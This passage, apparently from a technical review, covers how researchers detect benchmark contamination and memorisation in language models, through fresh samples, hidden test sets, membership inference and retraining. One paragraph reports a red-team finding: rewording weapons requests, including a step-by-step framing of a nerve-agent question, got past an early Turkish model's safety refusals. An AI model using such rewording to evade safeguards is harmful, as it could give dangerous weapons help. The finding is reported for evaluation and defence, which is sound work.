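Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models on the original questions and the plain variants. They left out OpenAI's four models and, for technical reasons, one other. Their main objection is that the effective number of draws is far below 5,000, as in other tests built from templates, and that there are only 100 originals to compare the variants with.

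They therefore used a mixed model, which is a regression that gives every template its own level of difficulty. For a variant or original of template t,

log(odds of a correct answer) = a + bV + u_t,

where V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u_t is the template's own easiness, and b is the change that comes from being a variant, which is assumed to be the same for every template. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If b is −0.5, for example, a template that the model solves 90% of the time in its original form drops to about 84%, and one that it solves half the time drops to about 38%.

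To estimate the uncertainty in b, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. They counted the change as statistically significant if b had the same sign in more than 97.5% of the fits.

Only 8 of the 20 models passed. This count is not corrected for the number of tests, and about one false alarm would be expected in 20 tests.

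They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions is 0.12, so the share of numbers below a given cut-off differs by up to 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed a slight shift but did not think it mattered, because the models they checked were good at arithmetic with numbers of this size.

To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues controlled for the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question in the regression. A question that mentions 50 and 120 scores 2 higher on this measure than one that mentions 5 and 12. With this term included, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

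Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If each problem takes four calculations, this difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points. Its score fell by 8 points, so arithmetic slips could explain some of the fall but probably not most of it.

Długosz and colleagues also varied the prompt. When phi-2 wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic, its drop in performance was no longer significant, which suggests that calculation errors had caused the drop. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop was significant only with the original prompt, and large numbers didn't explain it. The researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

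The re-evaluation weakens the original conclusion but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score on 100 original questions is imprecise, so the test could easily miss a real fall of a few points. The re-evaluation also did not cover questions with extra conditions or irrelevant remarks, where the falls were much larger. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent, so neither study provides much evidence about the best models of 2026.

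Mirzadeh and colleagues had already replied to an earlier, similar critique by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that compares the 50 scores on the variants with the original score as if the original score were exact, and the critics objected that it is also an estimate. In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think it makes little sense to treat a reasoner as having a fixed chance of solving any question. They argue that a true reasoner who can solve a question should also solve it practically every time with different names, and that Gemma2-9b does not do this.

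This is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't show whether the models memorised answers. Random slips alone would produce some failures on changed questions, as with the memorisation score of Xie and colleagues. Memorised answers would make a model do better on the original questions on average, and the significance tests are meant to determine whether the models did.

### Tests with no imitation involved

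Some newer benchmarks come with their own generators, so a second test set doesn't have to be matched to the first. *QEncodeBench* (Che, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing code for a phase oracle, a piece of a quantum circuit that marks exactly the solutions to a given problem. One program generates the problems, and another checks each circuit on every possible input. The researchers published a fixed set and then generated 126 new problems from random seeds that they had kept separate.

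Without its reasoning mode, the model used for the comparison solved 10.0% of the fixed set and 9.5% of the new one. With reasoning, it solved 45.4% and 52.4%. The higher score on the new set with reasoning is the opposite of what memorisation would cause, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The new set has only 126 problems, so the margin on the 52.4% is almost 9 points either way and the comparison could miss a modest memorisation effect. There was also little reason to expect one, since the benchmark was new and the model had probably never trained on it. The result is most useful as a baseline for repeating the comparison once the fixed set has been public for a few years.

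The cause of a drop in score is clearest when the tester also knows the training data. *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) describes building a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters. In one of the release tests, an early version refused all 64 requests about chemical, biological and incendiary weapons. But the test used the same request template as the safety training data, and when Teke reworded the requests in ways that were not in the data, the same model refused only 34. It refused a plain question about how to make a nerve agent, but answered when the user asked for a step-by-step account.

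The scores had shown no sign of a problem. Teke noticed it when reading the transcripts, where one answer copied training text word for word. For the next versions, Teke wrote ten request templates for each weapon, with 24 to 68 wordings, and added similar-sounding harmless questions so that the model would not refuse everything. A script now checks that no test question is in the training data. The released model refused all 64 requests in new wordings, although Teke warns that it will not withstand a determined attacker.

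### Newly dated problems

Another way to get unseen questions is to keep collecting new ones and record their dates, since a model can't have trained on a question that appeared after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench does this for programming contest problems, and Che and colleagues cite its 2024 finding that some models scored sharply lower on problems published after their training data ended. The same logic applies to the AIME results in the previous section, where random rewards helped much more on the 2024 competition than on the 2025 one.

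A model may score lower on problems published after its training data ended because it memorised earlier problems or because the later ones are harder. Comparing models whose training data ended at different times helps to separate these explanations. If memorisation causes the fall, each model's score should drop at its own cut-off date, whereas if the problems became harder, all the scores should drop at the same time.

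### ARC Prize's public and hidden tasks

A benchmark's makers can also create all the questions together and keep some secret. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, works this way. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public test tasks and 240 hidden ones.

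Half of the hidden tasks are "semi-private". ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the companies' servers. The companies must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. This is partly why it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. The other half are fully private, and competition entries must solve them without internet access.

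When someone submits a system for verification, ARC Prize compares its scores on the public and semi-private tasks. It accepts a new result only if the two are close enough, and how close depends on how well the sets match in difficulty:

| Version | Which set is easier | Largest accepted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 |

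A three-point limit is strict for sets of 120 tasks, because even if a system has a true accuracy of 75% on both sets, its two scores will differ by more than three points about half the time by chance. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that its developers tuned on the public tasks. It scored 76.11% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, and the paper presents this small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. That may be right, but with so few tasks the scores are also consistent with a true gap of 10 points.

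ARC Prize also tracks how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes over the years. Public tasks are easier to overfit, so it treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap would also narrow if models could solve nearly all the tasks in both sets.

A hidden set has a more basic weakness if it closely resembles the public one. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains how a developer could exploit this. A model repeatedly invents tasks like the public ones, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, the model has practised on many that are similar to the hidden ones, even though it has never seen the hidden ones themselves. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it.

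In a published line of reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. The prompt showed the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material. It is much weaker evidence of how the model solved the tasks, since the colour code does not reveal the rule for solving a task.

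For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, a catalogue entry for the benchmark, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. It adds that ARC Prize does not regard public scores as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems on those games.

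ARC Prize bases its verified scores on the semi-private tasks. Unless those tasks have leaked, a high score can't be the result of memorised solutions, though it could still be partly the result of practice on many similar games.

The score on the games may also depend on how the model retains what it has learned. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second set-up uses features designed by the model's developer, such as one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. ARC Prize reports results from the two set-ups separately. A fair comparison between models, or between public and hidden games, needs scores from the same set-up.

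## Detecting memorisation from a model's outputs and probabilities

A fresh sample shows how well a model does on new items, but not which old ones it has memorised. To find that out, researchers examine the text the model writes in response to the old items and the probabilities it gives to each token. These methods are most useful for benchmarks that have no generator to produce new items, but most of them still need some unseen items for comparison.

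### Extracting text from a prefix

The simplest method needs only the model's output. The tester gives the model the beginning of an item, lets it continue with the most likely token at each step, and compares the result with the real text. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen on MATH-500 this way. If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage, such as a random serial number, the passage was almost certainly in its training data.

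Failure to reproduce a training text is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorised it. Morris and colleagues trained some models from which they could extract none of the training texts, although a method based on probabilities identified those texts almost perfectly. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. And supervised fine-tuning often trains a model only on the answers, so the model may have stored an answer without being able to continue the question.

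A correct continuation is also weak evidence of memorisation if the model could have worked it out, as it could the value of 2^100. Even a long output can be easy to predict. A model that writes "cat" a thousand times when told to do so hasn't necessarily memorised anything.

Morris and colleagues asked models to complete 64-token web passages from the first 32 tokens. Models trained on very few passages completed all of them. With more training passages, the success rate fell, then levelled off at almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen. The remaining successes were therefore due to good prediction rather than memorisation. The same comparison with unseen text makes Qwen's completions of MATH-500 problems convincing evidence of memorisation, since it completed none of the newer problems.

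### Counting memorisation in bits

Morris and colleagues define memorisation as the information a model holds about its training data beyond what knowledge of the generative process would supply. To apply this definition to one item and one model, they count the bits needed to write the item down. The best code for an item with probability p uses −log₂ p bits, so likelier items need fewer bits.

Write θ for the generative process, θ̂ for the trained model and x for the item. The *unintended memorisation* of x is

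−log₂ p(x | θ) − [−log₂ max{p(x | θ̂), p(x | θ)}].

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode x using only the process. The term in brackets is the number needed using either the process or the model, whichever predicts x better. The difference is the number of bits the model saves, which is never negative.

Any particular sequence of eight fair coin flips has a probability of 1/256, so it takes 8 bits to encode. If the trained model gives each recorded flip a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and takes only 1.2 bits. The model has memorised the other 6.8 bits. A model that gives every flip a probability of 0.5 has memorised nothing. For the biased coin in the earlier example, only the reduction in bits beyond that from knowing the bias would count as memorisation. For a sum, knowing arithmetic is enough to give the right answer a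 probability close to 1, so almost no further reduction is possible.

The earlier figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from adding up these savings over random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on more and more strings until the total savings stopped rising. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 complete strings. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

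Ordinary text has no known generative process, so the researchers used another language model in its place as a reference, usually a larger one trained on more data. This makes the measurement less exact, because a general pattern that the trained model learned but the reference model missed will count as memorisation. In these experiments, the models stored individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and only then began to do better on new text. Data from a known generator needs no substitute, as long as one can calculate the probability of each instance.

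### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means trying to tell whether a particular item was in the training data. The basic version requires access to the probability p that the model gives each token. The tester computes the item's loss, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, and guesses that the item was in the training data if the loss is below some cut-off. A variant called Min-K% averages over only the least likely tokens, because a text from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probability. Other versions compare the loss with that of a second model, to allow for text that any model would predict well. The GSM1k study used a measure of the basic kind, based on the probabilities of GSM8K questions, and found it only weakly related to the drops in accuracy.

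How well this works depends on the amount of training data relative to the model's size. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to their small models and used it to predict results for larger ones. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. The score is F1, which combines the share of training items the method finds with how often its guesses are right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

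| Training passages (64 tokens each) | Tokens per parameter | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The formula is

F1 = ½(1 + 1.34 σ(−0.034(r − 33.14))), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the number of training passages per thousand parameters. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, but its constants reproduce its predictions only in this form.) Modern language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which makes r about 1,560 and the predicted score 0.50. On the average item of such a large training set, this kind of membership inference should therefore fail.

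Detection should be far easier after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning sets are much smaller and models often go through them many times. The formula comes from models trained from scratch, so it can't predict exactly how much easier. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on data that included 64 problems from MATH-500. After two passes, a problem from training had a lower loss than an unseen one 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91), compared with 49% before fine-tuning.

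### The need for a matched comparison group

A low loss can mean that the model has seen an item or that the item is easy to predict. To tell which, the tester needs to know the usual loss on equally predictable unseen items, and the surest way to get these is to draw a fresh sample from the same process. This is easy with a generator. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, tested detectors on Knights and Knaves puzzles by training models on existing puzzles and generating new ones for comparison.

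Without a generator, researchers have often divided texts by date, treating those from before a model's training cut-off as seen and later ones as unseen. But later texts also mention new names and events, so a simple classifier can separate the two groups by their words, without using the language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr reported that such "blind" classifiers did better than membership inference attacks on large pretrained models. A high score on such a test is therefore not evidence that the method has detected memorisation.

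Dai and colleagues guard against this by requiring their probes, which use a model's internal results, to beat a blind classifier. On Wikipedia texts divided by date, the best probe clearly beat the blind classifier, with an AUC of 0.78. On two sets of chat data, where the unseen items had been held out of the same training mix, the best probes reached only 0.55 and 0.61. The lack of a date split is one possible reason for the lower scores, but the models and training stages also differed.

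Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, set out an exact test that uses a matched group. Their experiments are on image generators, but the reasoning doesn't depend on images. They take equal numbers of training images and held-out images from the same pool and measure how much more the generator's output resembles the training images. Then they shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" at random, measure again, and repeat this 199 times. If the generator has stored nothing about its particular training images, the true labels are no different from any random labelling. The p-value is

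p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + 199),

so if no shuffle scores as high as the true labels, p is 0.005.

An older test checks whether generated images lie closer to the training images than held-out images do. It flagged 10 of 24 generators that reproduced practically nothing. If a generator makes very typical images, they will be close to all real images, including those it has never seen. In a numerical example, a model with no access to the training data scored −9.8 on the older test, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of copying. The shuffling test gave p = 0.91, which is no evidence of copying.

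Even a properly matched test can be misread. Majhi and Bagchi used the shuffling test to measure how often a generated image's nearest neighbour was a training image, and it flagged 7 of the 24 generators. These generators depended on their particular training images but weren't copying them. A version of the test that counted only near-copies flagged none. Similarly, a language model may give its training texts a slightly higher probability without being able to reproduce any of them.

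The choice of comparison group matters most when testing whether a single item was memorised. An image generated from a caption naturally resembles the caption's original picture more than it resembles an unrelated one, so comparing with random images produced 596 false discoveries among 2,365 images that were not memorised. A comparison with control images, tested in the same way as the suspects, confirmed 36 of 61 suspected cases at an expected false-discovery rate of 5%. For a released model, there is usually no random set of held-out items, so one has to assume that the controls are a good match.

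### Shuffled orders and added context

A tester can also get a comparison group by shuffling the dataset. A model that trained on a benchmark file may have learned the order of its questions. The tester joins the questions in their published order, computes the log probability of the whole text, and does the same for, say, 99 shuffled orders. If the model never saw the file and the published order is arbitrary, that order has a 1 in 100 chance of having the highest log probability. Oren, Meister and colleagues published a contamination test based on this idea.

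This method needs token probabilities and a dataset whose examples are in arbitrary order. If the questions go from easy to hard, for example, the published order may be more predictable even to a model that wasn't trained on it. Generated datasets suit the test because each instance is an independent draw. But the test doesn't show which items a model has stored, and it misses datasets that the developers shuffled before training. Since shuffling is standard in fine-tuning, the test is of little use for detecting fine-tuning data.

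CoDeC, described in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), measures how another item from the same dataset changes the model's confidence. It also needs token probabilities. The tester computes the average log probability of an item's tokens, puts another item from the dataset in front of it, and computes the average again. The change is averaged over five choices of the added item. The dataset's score is the share of items whose probability falls:

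score = (number of items with a negative average change) / (number of items).

An example of the same kind should help a model with unfamiliar data because it shows the format and style. If the model has already memorised the data, the example should add little and may interfere with recall.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used CoDeC to check their test data. Qwen3-4B had a CoDeC score of 45.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 28.2% on GSM8K. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is older than both benchmarks, had scores of 14.9% and 1.3%. Both models had a score of 0% on problems from the iGSM generator.

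This is consistent with Qwen having seen the public benchmarks, but the score doesn't directly measure how much it had memorised. Pythia scored 14.9% on MATH, so a model can get a positive score without exposure, and Pythia is also a smaller model. A score of zero doesn't rule out memorisation either. The researchers made a version of GSM8K that kept the original word problems but gave new meanings to the four arithmetic operations. All five models they checked scored 0% on it, though they could still have known the word problems. Every item had to explain its operations, so adding a second item probably made this shared format much easier to predict. iGSM problems are also built from a few sentence patterns, which could hide memorisation in the same way.

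*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes running CoDeC on the trained model and also searching the training data. Combining the two makes sense because CoDeC can detect that a model is familiar with a benchmark but can't identify the source of that familiarity.

### Small changes to programming problems

When testers can't get a model's probabilities, they can change an item slightly and see whether the answer gets worse. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, did this with eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. They reworded problems written in English and replaced variable names in programs with random ones, at five increasing levels of change. Each model answered each version three times. They defined *sensitivity* as the largest drop in average performance between consecutive levels, assuming that performance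 falls suddenly on memorised items and gradually on others.

StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most of the code-writing benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their repairs, all eight models were below 0.1. On Defects4J, a widely used set of Java bugs, their sensitivity ranged from 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues had expected higher values because researchers had long suspected that CVEFixes and Defects4J had leaked into training data. They suggest that the models may have learned to generalise from this material.

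The result for APPS is plausible because the study lists APPS among StarCoder's training data. But the study also lists CodeContest, and StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out on it, so the method seems to have detected the model's exposure to APPS and missed its exposure to CodeContest.

Djiré and colleagues point out that high sensitivity may only mean that a model doesn't understand the problem well enough to handle a new wording. They also suggest that a model trained on an item very many times may tolerate small changes to it, which could explain the low sensitivity on CVEFixes and Defects4J. The changes in this study did not alter the correct answer, so a model that recognised the item could repeat its stored answer and still be right. Xie and colleagues' logical changes to their puzzles avoid this problem because they make the stored answer wrong.

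### After reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning usually doesn't train a model to reproduce a given text, so it leaves less evidence in the probabilities that membership inference measures. Tao and colleagues found that existing detectors did little better than chance at identifying the problems used in this kind of training.

The Self-Critique method tests how easily a model can change its approach. The tester has the model solve a problem, then shows it its own solution and asks for a different one. At each token, the tester computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. If the pattern of uncertainty is very similar in the two solutions, the model may have settled on one line of reasoning during training. On Knights and Knaves, with newly generated puzzles for comparison, the AUC was 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.63 for a DeepSeek model.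 These values are too low to judge a single puzzle, but the method could be informative over a large set.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, got weaker results for Self-Critique in a similar set-up, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.54 on the same kind of puzzle. Their own method needs only the model's answers. They sample several answers to a problem and match each one with the most similar other answer. The distance between the two is the number of character or token edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer answer. The average of the smallest distances tends to be lower for problems used in training, because reinforcement fine-tuning makes the answers to them more alike. Their method got AUCs of 0.80 and 0.68 on Knights and Knaves.

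Zhang and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on four released models, but this comparison was less fair. The seen problems came from each model's training data and the unseen ones from other benchmarks, such as AIME, so they could differ in style and difficulty. Ordinary loss-based detection also did better on these models (AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72) than in the controlled tests (0.44 to 0.59), so some of the success on released models may come from differences between the two groups of problems.

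Other methods need more access to the model. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of training in a model's internal layers and reports better detection than output-based methods. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes comparing the trained model's behaviour with a reference model's.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can also weaken signals left by earlier supervised training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with other data. Loss-based detection had an average AUC of 0.75, which fell to 0.61 after reinforcement fine-tuning on other problems. The model still scored 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model never trained on their questions.

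In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models that were already good at reasoning on worked solutions to benchmark problems. Most detectors did little better than chance, because the models had become about as confident on unseen problems from the same benchmarks as on the ones they had trained on. The models may have learned something that works across the whole benchmark, as may have happened in the soft contamination experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues. Testing on a fresh sample did not reveal the contamination in those experiments either.

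### Disagreements with a fresh-sample test

In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, accuracy changed but the usual detectors failed to identify the training problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B with reinforcement learning on 640 problems, including 64 from MATH-500. Accuracy on those 64 rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on 64 unseen MATH-500 problems fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The loss on the reference solutions increased by about the same amount for both groups, so detection by loss stayed at chance, with an AUC of 0.49.

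The 8.2-point gap is not firmly established, since its 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points. More than half of the change also came from the model getting worse on unseen problems rather than better on the ones it had practised. Still, a detector that relies on the probability of a reference solution can easily miss this kind of training, because the reward did not depend on the solution's wording.

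The opposite disagreement arises when a model has both stored its training data and learned a general procedure. With the addition model of Du and colleagues, for example, a detector should identify the false totals as memorised while a fresh sample would show excellent generalisation, and both results would be correct. A model may also have stored the text of a benchmark's questions without their answers. Detectors could then give a strong signal even though the stored text had not improved the model's accuracy.

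If a model scores lower on an imitation of an old benchmark than on the original, but the detectors find no sign of memorisation, the new questions may be harder, or the model may have had training that the detectors can't identify.

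## Detecting memorisation from the training data and by retraining

A model's outputs and probabilities can suggest that it was trained on a text, but they can't show where in its training the text appeared. If the training data is public, researchers can search it for the text. They can also retrain the model without the text and see what changes. For the leading commercial models, only the developers can do either.

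### Shared words and shared meaning

The simplest search is for long runs of text that a test item shares with the training data. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to Spiesberger and colleagues.

Suppose a test asks, "What instrument does a weather station use to measure the pressure of the air?" A web page that copies this 14-word question shares two runs of 13 words with it, so the search catches the copy. If the page has "find" instead of "measure", the longest shared run is eight words and the search misses it.

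A reworded question can share even less. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a test question about "a tool for indicating air pressure" and a training question about which weather instrument measures air pressure. Both are multiple-choice questions with the answer "barometer", but the longest run of words they share is "air pressure".

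Searching for shorter runs of words catches more copies but also flags stock phrases, which is a bigger problem with generated puzzles. If every puzzle opens with the same explanation of knights and knaves, a 13-word search will flag every fresh puzzle as a copy. Comparing templates, as the iGSM researchers did, avoids this problem.

To find reworded items, which the standard filters mostly miss, researchers compare the texts' embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have to choose a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Any threshold will misclassify some pairs. In the Olmo 3 data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. Only 28.4%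 of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so they had to search well beyond the closest match to find the other duplicates.

The usual remedy is to have a language model judge the closest matches as a second step. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that this was more accurate than either kind of search alone.

Searching the training data takes a lot of computation to set up but little to repeat. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes an index for exact searches of Olmo 3's pretraining data, about 6 trillion tokens. The index took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build and filled 52 terabytes. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 graphics processors to embed the 260 gigabytes they searched.

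A search can also pick out test items with no close match in training. Hartill and colleagues compared each test item with the training items, averaging the similarity of the questions and of the answers on a scale up to 100. They called a test item "unmemorisable" if its closest training item scored below 60 and the two answers had no words in common. They then trained two versions of a small language model, one with extra synthetic data meant to teach simple numerical reasoning. The extra data improved performance on the unmemorisable items by 9.0% in DROP and 25.7% in ROPES, two reading tests that require reasoning.

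Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these gains, because both versions had the same pretraining and the extra data contained nothing close to the test items. But some of the synthetic data resembled DROP in vocabulary and in the reasoning it required, so the DROP result may not extend far beyond questions of that kind.

### Why a match is only an opportunity

Finding a test item in the training data shows that the model could have stored it, but not that it did or that storing it helps on the test. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Hubble*. They pretrained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with test questions and other material added. They randomly chose whether each question appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

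In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the test sets. When the researchers put the same copies into 500 billion tokens, memorisation increased more slowly with the number of copies. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of a smaller model's training, the model showed no measurable memorisation by the end. An overlap search would have found the same matches in all these cases.

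WinoGrande questions ask which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. When Wei and colleagues planted some of these questions in one format and tested them in another, the models did worse on them than on questions they had never seen. Planting paraphrases of MMLU questions did not enable a model to answer the originals.

The planted questions also brought little or no improvement on unseen questions from the same test sets. Spiesberger and colleagues got large gains on unseen murder mysteries, but their duplicates came with worked solutions and made up at least 5% of the fine-tuning data. All the material planted in *Hubble* made up less than 0.1% of the pretraining data.

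### Training with and without an item

*Counterfactual memorisation* measures how much a model's performance on an item depends on having trained on it. Feldman proposed the idea in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to language models. The memorisation of an item x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S].

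S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M scores that model's performance on x, for example as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average over many choices of S and many training runs.

Suppose we fine-tune 400 models, each on a random quarter of a set of puzzles. About 100 of them will have trained on any given puzzle. For three puzzles, the results might be:

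| Puzzle | Solved by models trained on it | Solved by the other models | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 of 100 | 12 of 300 | 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94 |
| B | 98 of 100 | 285 of 300 | 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 |
| C | 10 of 100 | 24 of 300 | 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 |

The models memorised the answer to A. They can solve B without training on it, and can rarely solve C even after training on it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary text, where the hardest documents had low scores because the models could not learn them.

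This is the most direct causal measure for a single item because the models that train on it are chosen at random, so on average the two groups of models differ only in whether they trained on it. It compares models on the same item, whereas the detectors described earlier have to compare an item with others that may be easier or harder.

A fresh-sample score averages over items that no model trained on, so it can't show whether a model memorised puzzle A. If the items are drawn independently from one process, though, their average memorisation equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap of models trained on samples of that size. In the news articles that Zhang and colleagues studied, the models predicted 47.59% of tokens correctly in training articles and 31.09% in unseen ones, so average memorisation should be about 0.165. Individual articles varied widely. A report printed in capitals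 scored 0.65, while templated articles about stock options scored less than 0.04.

Measuring memorisation by leaving out one item at a time and retraining takes too much computation to be practical. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that a standard error of 0.1 for each of 50,000 items would take millions of training runs. Training on random subsets takes far fewer runs because every model provides evidence about every item. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 to 4,000 runs per set of images. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models per dataset, each with about 112 million parameters, and found that document rankings computed from two separate groups of 96 models were already much the same.

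A precise score for one item requires more models. With 100 models in one group and 300 in the other, and success rates near 50%, the margin of error is still about 11 percentage points either way.

The measure can miss memorisation of examples that have duplicates. If the data contains a reworded copy of puzzle A, many of the models that did not train on A will have trained on the copy, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Zhang and colleagues found that, among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores. Measuring the effect of contamination would require removing all the copies together. If the models start from the same pretrained model, the comparison can't detect anything that model had already memorised.

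The same set of models can show whether training on one item helps with another. Feldman and Zhang found 1,298 ImageNet test images for which exactly one memorised training image made a large difference. The test image and the training image usually looked alike. Removing the 32% of training images with the highest memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. This supports Feldman's argument that a model has to memorise rare examples to do well on the rare cases that resemble them.

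### New strings instead of retraining

When the generative process is known, a fresh sample can take the place of much of the retraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. They wanted to separate storing a string from learning the grammar, so they compared the loss on a training string with the lowest loss a model ever reaches on that string without training on it:

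contextual memorisation = (lowest loss without the string − loss with it) / lowest loss without the string.

Suppose a model is trained without a string, and its loss on that string falls to 0.8 as it learns the grammar, then rises to 1.0 as it starts to memorise other strings. If a model trained with the string has a loss of 0.6 on it at that point, contextual memorisation is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.25. Comparing the two losses at the same point in training would give (1.0 − 0.6)/1.0, or 0.4, because it would include the rise in loss caused by memorising other strings.

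Ghosh and colleagues noticed that strings equally common under a grammar had similar losses, so they could use a new string of the same frequency as a stand-in for the training string, with low approximation error. It is less clear whether this would work for logic puzzles, since two puzzles can be equally likely under the generator but differ greatly in difficulty.

Their measures sometimes gave opposite results. In one example, the models memorised common strings first according to a test that counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed limit. According to both measures based on leaving the string out of training, they memorised the rarest string first, because the rules behind common strings can be learned from other strings. Under these two measures, the models had also memorised some training strings by the time they did best on new ones.

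### Estimating a document's influence

Nobody can retrain a large language model hundreds of times, so researchers estimate what retraining would show. An *influence function* approximates how the model would change if one training document x counted slightly more:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

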